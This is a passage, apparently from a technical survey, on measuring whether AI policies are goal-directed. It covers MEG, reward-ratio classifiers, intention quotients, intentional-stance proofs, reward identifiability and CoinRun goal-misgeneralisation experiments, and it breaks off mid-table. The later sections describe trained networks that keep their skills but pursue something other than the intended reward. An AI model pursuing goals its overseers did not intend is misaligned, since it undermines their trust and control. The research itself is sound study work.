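The first experiment used policies that make a random move a fixed share of the time and the best move otherwise. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 with 10 per cent random moves to 0.20 with 50 per cent and 0.008 with 90 per cent. The score for the best goal the search could find fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to 0.09. Both declines are expected, since a policy that acts almost at random doesn't appear to pursue any goal.

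The initial drop is larger than one might expect. In the second experiment, an optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 for the environment's reward. Choosing at random one time in ten removed more than nine-tenths of that score, if the settings were otherwise the same. The soft-optimal model probably explains the drop. A random choice near the cliff can lose a lot of reward, and the model assigns such mistakes a very low probability unless β is low, but a low β makes its predictions vague everywhere. The score therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a policy makes as well as the number.

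The second experiment used only optimal policies and made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Every policy in the table is optimal, yet the score for the environment's reward falls by about half, though not steadily, as the goal gets easier. When the goal is large, many different policies do well, so doing well is weak evidence that a policy was aiming at the goal. Similarly, when nearly every move in a chess position wins, an observer learns little about whether a player wants to win from seeing it play a winning move.

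The score for the best goal found stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's route much better than one that rewards all four. The search can miss higher-scoring goals, since the goals it found in the first row averaged 34.3 while the environment's own reward scores 37.8.

These experiments ran on a laptop. The soft-optimal policy requires a value for every action in every state, which is easy for forty squares but infeasible for chess. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the values by sampling, which would give an approximate lower bound, and they hope that representing utilities with neural networks will help the method scale. The tester must also be able to run other policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. The score covers only the situations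 the policy reaches, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one early move leads them to different situations.

### How many goals a policy would suit

Xu and Rivera's ratio does not need a candidate goal. It is the chance of getting a policy by optimizing a random reward, divided by the chance of getting it by choosing actions at random. In a world with ten states and four actions, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Suppose one of them is optimal for one random reward in 100,000. Choosing an action at random for each state produces that policy once in 1,048,576 tries on average, so the ratio is about 10.5.

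MEG is high when few policies do well on the goal, while Xu and Rivera's ratio is high when the policy does well on many goals. A policy that is perfect for one peculiar reward, and for hardly any others, could therefore have the highest possible MEG score and a low ratio. Both measures capture something people might mean by "goal-directed", but MEG is closer to single-mindedness and the ratio is closer to a general tendency to act as if something were at stake.

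Xu and Rivera use a classifier because nobody can check every possible reward. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy and assigns probability p to a policy having come from a random reward, then by Bayes' rule the ratio is p/(1 − p). A ratio of 10.5 corresponds to p = 0.91.

In Xu and Rivera's 10,000 small artificial worlds, a simple statistical classifier given a few hand-picked features, such as how many other states were within reach, did about as well as a small neural network. The same features failed to separate policies optimal for sparse rewards from those optimal for dense ones. The Taxi classifiers could separate the two, but they rated policies trained on the game's ordinary reward as products of a dense reward, however long the training lasted, even though that reward is fairly sparse. Xu and Rivera suggest that this happened because a taxi can collect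 the large delivery reward only once, whereas a policy trained on a random sparse reward can keep looping through a good state.

If so, the classifier had learned what the training examples looked like, not whether a policy pursued a goal. A classifier that sees only a few features can at best estimate the ratio for those features. The ratio may still be a reasonable definition, even though these estimates of it are poor.

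The LLaMA-2-7B classifier, which used activations rather than behaviour, identified models trained on every token with over 70 per cent accuracy. It also placed models trained on ten tokens per text between those trained on one and those trained on all. In another trial, it labelled a model trained on people's preferences between answers as sparsely trained about 66 per cent of the time. Xu and Rivera call that result tentative. They also acknowledge that they used a single base model and that the classifiers may have picked up quirks of fine-tuning.

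### Between the worst and the best achievable chance

A third measure comes from the question of legal responsibility. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, an investigator might want to know whether the car's policy was steering towards that outcome. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the policy with the best and worst policies for bringing about the outcome:

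scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_max is the highest probability of the outcome that any policy could achieve from the current state, P_min is the lowest, and P_π is the probability under the actual policy. The scope of agency measures how much difference the policy could make. The quotient ranges from 0, for a policy that avoids the outcome as well as possible, to 1, for one that pursues it as well as possible. Over a sequence of states, the investigator averages the quotients, giving more weight to states with a larger scope.

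In the mouse's grid, the best policy always gets the cheese and the worst never does, so the quotient is the probability that the mouse gets the cheese under the policy being scored.

| Chance of going to the cheese | MEG, in nats | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

Cano Córdoba and colleagues modelled an accident in which a car hits someone at a crosswalk on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. Their model had about 120,000 states, and a program called a model checker computed the exact probabilities. The researchers drew conclusions only when the scope was at least 0.5. They then took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

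For the recorded accident, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change what happened. The accident alone therefore could not show whether the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. The researchers generated variations in which the road was more or less slippery, the pedestrian was more or less cautious, or the truck was gone. With 21 scenarios, the first car's policy had a quotient of 0.86 and a scope of 0.52, which counted as evidence that it was trying to hit the pedestrian. Another policy had a quotient of 0.14, which counted as evidence that it was not. A third policy's quotient was still about 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so the result was inconclusive. These policies had been almost impossible to tell apart on the original accident.

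The investigator also decides which policies are eligible for comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that never moves would make P_min unrealistically low. The exclusion is sensible, but it makes the quotient depend partly on a judgement about what counts as reasonable driving.

The quotient doesn't compare a policy with chance, so it is misleading when a goal is very easy or very hard. Suppose random play reaches some outcome 95 per cent of the time, though a policy trying to prevent it always could. A random policy then has a quotient of 0.95 and a MEG score of 0. Or suppose random play wins a game once in a million attempts, perfect play always wins, and a learned policy wins 20 per cent of the time. The learned policy's quotient is about 0.2, which under the thresholds would count as evidence that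 it isn't trying to win, even though that win rate would be nearly impossible by luck.

A high quotient can also reflect a side effect. A car in a hurry might rarely brake, and could be close to the best policy for hitting pedestrians even though its goal has nothing to do with them. To tell which goal the car has, a tester would have to compare how well "hit the pedestrian" and "arrive early" predict its actions, and the quotient does not predict actions. Cano Córdoba (2025) is similarly cautious in *Towards Responsible AI*, claiming only evidence of intention because a random policy might behave the same way by chance. He adds that a policy that does aim at an outcome may fall short of the maximum because its training stopped early, it is balancing several goals, or it learned in an environment slightly different from the investigator's model.

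The crosswalk model is far larger than CliffWorld, and the analysis of 21 scenarios took about five minutes on an ordinary computer. But the method needs a correct model of everything relevant in the environment, as well as the policy in the form of a table of states and actions. A tester would first have to convert a neural network into such a table, at least for the states that matter.

### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

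Rajcic and Søgaard test behavioural measures, and MEG in particular, with variations on the mouse's grid. In one there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting it. A mouse wandering at random does as well as possible, and under a careless definition it would be perfectly goal-directed. In another, the mouse is replaced by a stone, which can't move, so the best it can do is nothing.

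MacDermott and colleagues proved that a policy gets a MEG score of zero for a utility function its actions can't affect. In that case every policy earns the same average utility, and the most random policy that earns it chooses uniformly. The agent model therefore contains only the uniform policy, which is also the rival, so the difference between them is zero. Dennett's lectern, described as wanting only to stay where it is, scores zero for the same reason.

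Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example, but they are not satisfied with the answer about the missing cheese. Zero is also the highest score that any behaviour could get in that grid, so on their reading all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues would describe the same zero as an absence of evidence, which they distinguish from evidence that there is no goal. Their description is better, because a hungry mouse and an indifferent one may behave identically in a grid without cheese, and telling them apart requires adding some.

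The next variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say the zero-influence result may or may not apply, depending on what "affecting" the utility means, because the mouse's choices still lead to different states. But the proof requires only that all policies earn the same average utility. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, every policy earns the same average and the score is zero. If it also depends on the route or arrival time, the averages differ and the score can be positive, but the tester has then described a different goal.

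These examples illustrate a more general complaint that measures of this kind conflate having a goal with being able to reach it. MEG does not fully avoid this problem. If two mice reach the cheese equally often, they get the same score, even if one wants it badly but has a poor sense of smell and the other has a keen sense of smell but is only mildly interested. Researchers working with language models have tried to address this by measuring the system's abilities separately.

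### Which cheese, and whose mouse

The zero-influence result does not help with the problem of granularity, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, or whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how anyone could distinguish a goal with n conditions from the same goal with one more. Two utility functions that rank everything in the grid the same way get the same score, even if they would rank things very differently in a grocery store.

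In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues computed a policy to be optimal for a goal of four squares, but that goal scored 18.9 while a narrower one scored 35.4. Anyone who saw only the scores would attribute the wrong goal to the policy. If the narrower goal counts as correct because the policy never heads for the other squares, then the score describes a pattern in the policy's behaviour, not what it was optimised for.

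A theorem in the same paper generalizes the problem. If everything a policy does to affect a distant outcome works through some earlier state of affairs, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues count this as an advantage because a tester can find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for the distant outcome. But the scores can't separate what a policy pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. A chess policy that always reaches won endgames might be pursuing victory or just won endgames.

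Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation puts two mice in the grid, each of which can smell the cheese and observe the other's choice. If each mouse's decision depends on the other's, the diagram of causes contains a loop, which MEG's causal models don't allow. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate or compete, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The difficulty remains if the mice take turns, because when one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

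Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out that, from one player's perspective, it makes no difference whether the other players follow sophisticated strategies or are just random events, provided the model gets the probabilities right. In many tests of game-playing policies, such as those in chess, a tester can therefore hold the opponent fixed, treat it as part of the environment and score the policy against it. The score applies only to that opponent, and the method fails if the opponent learns and adapts during the test.

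Rajcic and Søgaard are no more hopeful about looking for goals inside the system. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A mouse may also reliably get cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese internally. To illustrate the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and tried to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because they used activations instead of weights and because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the relevant sense.

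They recommend putting systems into realistic simulations with other agents and observing features such as persistence when conditions change. They allow that scores like MEG may still be useful if reported with their assumptions. For MEG, that means stating at least the environment, the outcomes that the utility function could depend on, and the use of chance as the baseline.

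## Why every policy fits some goal

MacDermott and colleagues ban utility functions that depend on a policy's own actions. Without this ban, anyone could write down a goal that perfectly fits any deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation.

Call the policy π, and give each action a in each situation s the utility

u(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

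The policy π receives a reward of 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it is optimal. A policy that acts differently in some situation receives 0 there and can't make up the loss later, because no step gives a reward above 1. So π is the only policy that is optimal in every situation. This argument doesn't depend on any facts about π or its environment, so it applies to a world-class chess program, a thermostat, and a network with random weights that always plays the move it rates highest.

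Policies that act partly at random need a different utility function. In the model behind MEG, the soft-optimal policy is exactly π if each action has utility ln π(a | s), β is 1, and π gives every action some probability. The probabilities π gives to actions in the next state sum to 1, so the softened maximum there is ln 1, or 0. The future therefore adds nothing to an action's value, which is ln π(a | s), and the model chooses that action with probability π(a | s).

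A test that scored only fit would therefore be useless, because an agent model and a device model would tie on every deterministic policy. The agent model with the trivial goal has a log loss of zero, the lowest possible, and so does a device model that copies the policy.

The trivial goal fits any record of moves, but nobody can write it down without already knowing the moves, so it can't be used to predict new ones. Suppose an observer has watched a program play 1,000 chess positions and considers every possible table of moves equally likely. In a new position with thirty legal moves, the tables that agree with the record are split evenly among the thirty, so the observer's prediction is no better than chance.

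### Inventing an environment along with the goal

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a more general result, in which both the system's beliefs and its goal are unknown. It imagines a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist invents a "teleo-environment", which need not resemble the system's real environment. It takes in the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step it also registers success or no success, which the system can't see. If the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success, the theorist may interpret the system as believing that it is in this environment and wanting that success.

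The problem is much harder when both beliefs and goals are unknown. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can infer from its actions what it believes about unattended food. If the observer knows neither the dog's beliefs nor its goals, many combinations of the two explain the same actions.

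Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* describes a "doom" environment in which success never happens, so all behaviour is equally good and therefore optimal. This interpretation is trivial because it doesn't favour any action. A stricter condition is that the system's behaviour must be the only optimal behaviour. Every deterministic system has an interpretation that meets this condition, and no other system does.

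The proof builds a testing environment for a given deterministic policy. Each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the system does what the policy would do. The first wrong action puts the system in the doom environment permanently. The policy itself is certain to succeed eventually. A system that gets its first action wrong has one chance of success and fails a quarter of the time. A system that makes its first mistake on its tenth action has ten chances and fails about once in a million attempts, which still makes it worse than the policy. The sensor readings are random, so any sequence of inputs might come up, and a mistake in response to any of them carries some risk.

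This is the trivial goal restated as a strange belief. The system acts as if it could not succeed by behaving in any other way.

A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right on its first move. Its chance of success is the average of those of two other systems, one that always starts left and one that always starts right, so one of them must do at least as well.

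### Systems with limited memory

Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so McGregor and colleagues also ask which behaviour is best within a restricted class. Their example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. A driver wants to take the second exit on a motorway with infinitely many identical exits, but has no memory and so can't tell whether any have gone by.

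If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of taking the second exit is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where the driver succeeds a quarter of the time. A memoryless driver who always exits or always continues never succeeds. A driver with memory could succeed every time, but among memoryless drivers the uniquely optimal policy is random, so uniquely optimal policies are no longer always deterministic.

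Limited memory also affects how the attributed beliefs change. If a system without such limits is optimal for some teleo-environment, its later behaviour is optimal for a version of that environment updated by Bayes' rule, with the extra assumption that success has not happened yet. The absent-minded driver does not fit this pattern, because it still tosses a coin after passing one exit, when a driver with updated beliefs would be sure that the next exit was the right one.

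Bounded rationality does not by itself separate agents from other systems. A tester free to choose the limits could choose a class containing only the system being tested, so any system could be made uniquely optimal in its class. The limits have to come from independent facts, such as a known amount of memory. McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may explain why some attributions are more natural than others, but say they have only started to work on this.

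### Rival hypotheses or two descriptions

McGregor and colleagues hold that a mechanistic description and a goal-based one are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not "two competing hypotheses". They say their theorem challenges approaches such as Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian test, which treats the two descriptions as competitors whose probabilities add up to 1. If every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some goal, no test can tell such systems apart by whether their behaviour is optimal for a goal.

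The maze results are still meaningful despite the theorem. The agent mixture there contained only the balloon goals and no trivial goal, so the two mixtures made different predictions. McGregor and colleagues' theorist also knows the complete policy and has nothing left to predict, whereas Orseau and colleagues' observer has only a partial record. But the theorem does mean that a posterior of 0.99 for "agent" can't be read as a 1 per cent chance that the system is a device, because it may well be both.

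McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework omits Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance do better than plainer descriptions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes how philosophers in Dennett's tradition use this requirement to answer the objection that they attribute beliefs to everything. The testing environment fails the requirement because describing that environment means first describing everything the system does.

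### Reading internal states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer already knows how the system works inside. Instead of comparing predictions, they ask whether the system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden and the decision-maker sees only clues to it.

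The system is a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. The observer invents a POMDP and matches each internal state with a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden states. For the interpretation to hold, when an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The machine's output in each state must also be the best action, given that state's belief and the rewards in the POMDP.

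One of their examples comes from a problem that E. J. Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, which the observer reads as certainty that the hidden state is 2. The machine then takes action 1, which in the invented world leads to state 1 half the time. Input 1 then arrives with probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. After input 1, Bayes' rule puts the new probability of state 1 at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. The machine's mechanism also moves the number from 0 to 0.25 when it receives input 1.

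These checks are stricter than fitting behaviour, because a given interpretation can pass them for one machine but not for another with identical outputs. They may be too strict for trained networks, since Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating.

Yet any deterministic machine with finitely many internal states passes under a trivial interpretation. An observer can interpret the machine as believing in a world whose hidden state is a copy of its own internal state, and as earning a reward of 1 for the output it actually produces there. Its beliefs are then always certain and update correctly, and its outputs are optimal. To exclude this case, the observer would have to decide in advance what the hidden states represent, such as an opponent's cards. Biehl and Virgo deliberately leave the invented world independent of the real one, so that a system can count as having consistent but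 mistaken beliefs. Researchers are still looking for a standard definition, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats a precise definition of goals and beliefs as pending.

### Which reward is the policy maximising?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied a similar problem for decades. They try to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, usually so that a machine can learn a task from a human expert. They generally assume that the environment is known, which removes one source of ambiguity but still leaves many rewards consistent with the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) therefore begins by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

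That set always includes any constant reward. If every action in every state pays 3, all policies are optimal. Multiplying a reward by 5 also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) analyses. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state and replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

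R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose there are three states, Start, Middle and End, and the discount factor is 0.9. From Start, a policy can go to End either directly or through Middle. Let the potentials be 4 for Start, 20 for Middle and 0 for End.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 |
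| Middle to End | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Start to End | 5 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 |

Under the original reward, the route through Middle is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the jump is worth 5. Under the shaped reward, the route through Middle is worth 14 − 0.9 × 10 = 5 and the jump is worth 1. Both totals have fallen by 4, the potential of Start, so the route through Middle is still better by the same margin. But the two rewards suggest very different motives. The original describes a policy that wants to finish and goes through Middle because that route earns the most, while the shaped reward describes one that wants to arrive at Middle and strongly dislikes leaving it.

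The same cancellation happens on any route. Arriving at a state adds its potential to the total, and leaving the state subtracts it, so only the starting state's potential remains.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how ambiguous the reward remains when an observer has unlimited data. An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best in each state, so it is compatible with any reward that keeps the same actions best. A soft-optimal policy reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the mistake is. If the observer knows β, the discount factor and the environment, the only remaining ambiguity comes from shaping and from moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

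The trivial goal for random policies falls within these limits. Let V(s) be the softened maximum of the action values in state s. The soft-optimal formula then implies that

(1/β) · ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average reward plus γ times the average V of the next state. So the right-hand side is the original reward, shaped with V as the potential and averaged over next states. This evidence therefore supports a goal that merely records how likely each action is as well as it supports the goal that produced the behaviour. More data cannot distinguish the two goals if the environment is fixed.

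This doesn't matter for many practical purposes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if engineers only want a machine to copy an expert in the same environment, they can use any reward with the same optimal policies. But it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what the goal is.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

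Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour fails to identify its goal when the observer doesn't know how rational the system is. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

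A chess program that brings its queen out early and loses games because of it fits four descriptions that predict the same moves in every position. Its goal might be to win, but it overrates early queen attacks. Its goal might be to make exactly the moves it makes, which it does flawlessly. It might have no goal, only a planner that produces these moves whatever the reward. Or its goal might be to lose, but it plans backwards, always choosing the moves it rates worst for losing.

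Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The flawless mover and the planner that ignores its reward are close to that minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a few instructions. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so a player that wants to lose and plans backwards is about as simple to describe as one that wants to win and plans normally.

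They argue that a sensible description of a human being is much more complex, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. They discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain, for example, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the degenerate descriptions.

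Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge gaps in the proof. It requires a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible description is a single digit. They also conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible descriptions have high complexity, and they support this with qualitative arguments about people.

The conjecture is less convincing for some machines. If a chess program explicitly searches for winning lines, the shortest description of its policy may well be that search together with the goal of winning. But "it wants to make whatever move this search produces" is only slightly longer, so simplicity gives the sensible description a small advantage that doesn't grow with more evidence. Orseau and colleagues' universal prior has a similar limit.

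People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. The usual ways of ruling out the trivial goal all rely on similar assumptions.

### Four ways to rule out the trivial goal

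Penalising complexity works well against long tables. Suppose a record contains 1,000 chess positions with thirty legal moves each. Writing out the trivial goal as a table takes 4.9 bits per position, or about 4,900 bits, the same as random guessing would need. An agent model that puts 30 per cent on each of three good moves, and spreads the rest evenly, needs about 2,370 bits if the program picks one of the three nine times in ten. This saves about 2.5 bits per position. If describing the goal and the method for finding good moves takes 20,000 bits, the agent model's total description becomes shorter than the table after about 8,000 positions.

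This reply assumes that real goals are short in the tester's chosen language. It also does little to rule out simple devices, because "It wants to do whatever this thermostat's rule says" is hardly longer than the rule itself.

MacDermott and colleagues' ban on utilities that depend on actions prevents some policies from being uniquely optimal for any goal. Suppose a policy always moves clockwise around a ring of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, although it could also move anticlockwise. For this policy to be uniquely optimal, moving to square 2 would have to be worth more than moving to square 4 when starting from square 1, but less when starting from square 3. Both can't be true if utility depends only on the square. Circling is therefore optimal only for goals under which turning back would be just as good.

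But the trivial goal is possible again if the state includes a record of the last move. Many environments keep such records, including chess games with move lists and computers that log every command. The ban assumes that the tester can separate what a system does from what results, and that the environment is known. In McGregor and colleagues' testing environment, success depends on whether the system has already fallen into doom, which is formally a fact about the environment and not an action.

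A tester can also restrict the test to a short list of goals, as Orseau and colleagues did with their balloons. This removes the trivial goal and makes the predictions easy to check. But as with the wall-following triangle, a negative result gives no evidence about goals that aren't on the list, so the tester has to know in advance which goals the system might plausibly have. People know this about dogs and other people. For a trained network, the training reward is a natural candidate, but the network may have learned to pursue something that nobody thought to include.

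The last option is to require one goal to explain behaviour in many tasks. Skalse and colleagues show why behaviour in a single environment is a weak guide to behaviour in others. Suppose a move leads left or right with equal probability, and its average reward is 1. The two results might be worth 1 each, or 101 and −99. The policy's behaviour in this environment can't distinguish these possibilities, but they lead to very different predictions if the move starts leading left every time. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on the result of a move, behaviour in one environment leaves the expected reward in another essentially unconstrained wherever the two work differently. They suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

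Requiring one goal for many tasks assumes that the system has the same goal in all of them and that the tester knows how well it plans. Adding tasks can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, because a system that wants to lose but chooses the worst actions for that goal behaves in every environment like one that wants to win and chooses the best. The tester must also choose the goal before seeing the new behaviour. Otherwise, someone could treat all the tasks as one large environment, label each state with its task, and write a single table of ones and zeros that covers them all.

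## Testing policies in changed environments

A policy's score can depend heavily on which situations it reaches. Suppose two policies start in a hallway with two doors. Behind the right-hand door are ten junctions, where both policies always take the only turn that leads to some cheese. Behind the left-hand door are ten more junctions and no cheese, and there both policies choose either turn with equal probability. The policies differ in only one of the 21 situations, the hallway, where the first always opens the right-hand door and the second always opens the left-hand door. Under MEG, the first policy scores 11 × ln 2, or 7.6 nats, for the goal of reaching the cheese. The second cannot score more than 0.69 nats.

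MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that interventions (deliberate changes to the environment or the system) might help. In the hallway, a tester could start each policy behind the door it never opens, and would find that the policies behave identically there. Interventions may also show which goals keep predicting a policy's behaviour and which fit only one set of situations.

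### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing how trained programs cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The goals "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" therefore predict the same behaviour in every level, so ordinary play cannot distinguish them.

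In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 100,000 CoinRun levels, then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The networks still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

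A policy that ignores the coin will still reach it fairly often, so the success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the network on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of that size, but Armstrong and colleagues think the network may just have been better at surviving and not getting stuck. In one level, the coin was visible behind the network's character, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

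Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, how often a policy would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their network hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the networks became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for a network to find coins anywhere. More variety was needed in mazes, where a network trained to find cheese near the top right corner still used the corner as a guide unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

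Armstrong and colleagues also tried to repair the network with ACE, a proprietary method that they promote in the paper. ACE used images from the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals that corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the end. The training record was consistent with both, so a person chose between them. The resulting policy got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for a policy that pursued the average of the two goals.

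### The coin, the wall or no goal at all

The result of moving the coin counts against the hypothesis that the network's goal was to get the coin, but it does not establish that the goal was to reach the end of the level. The goal might have been to touch the wall at the end, or simply to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the character could pass through. The character went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours the hypothesis that the goal was to move right.

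Another part of the same network pointed to a different goal. The training method was actor-critic, in which the actor chooses the moves and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. A tester who inferred the network's goal from the critic's estimates would therefore have predicted that the character would stop at the wall.

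The results still don't show that the CoinRun network should count as an agent. A device model such as "move right, and jump when something is in the way" might predict its play just as well. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using the test from *Agents and Devices*, so a policy shows it only if the agent mixture predicts the policy's behaviour in the new environment better than the device mixture does. But they did not compute those mixtures for CoinRun, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

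The maze results are better evidence of a goal. Reaching the top right corner takes a different sequence of moves in each maze, so no fixed sequence would predict the moves in all of them. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to reach a yellow line and then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. "Go to the yellow thing" predicts this behaviour better than "go to the line", though nobody could have inferred that from the training mazes.

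Langosco and colleagues did calculate both mixtures for scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The table gives the log losses.

| Scripted behaviour | Device | Agent | Posterior for "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |
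| Wanders unless it meets a memorised route | 69 | 72 | 0.0674 |

The test classifies the path to the wrong place as an agent's, as the definition requires. The result for the wandering path is less informative, as it was for the random path in *Agents and Devices*, because the device mixture's log loss is almost the same as the 69.3 that blind guessing would give over 50 steps.

### If actions had different effects

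In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the test in *Agents and Devices* could mistake such accidental success for agency because it uses only what a system actually does.

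They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse's decision, D, is to go left or right. The decision affects its position, X, which affects its utility, U:

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability p of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

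| p | q | Chance of cheese by going right | Chance by going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

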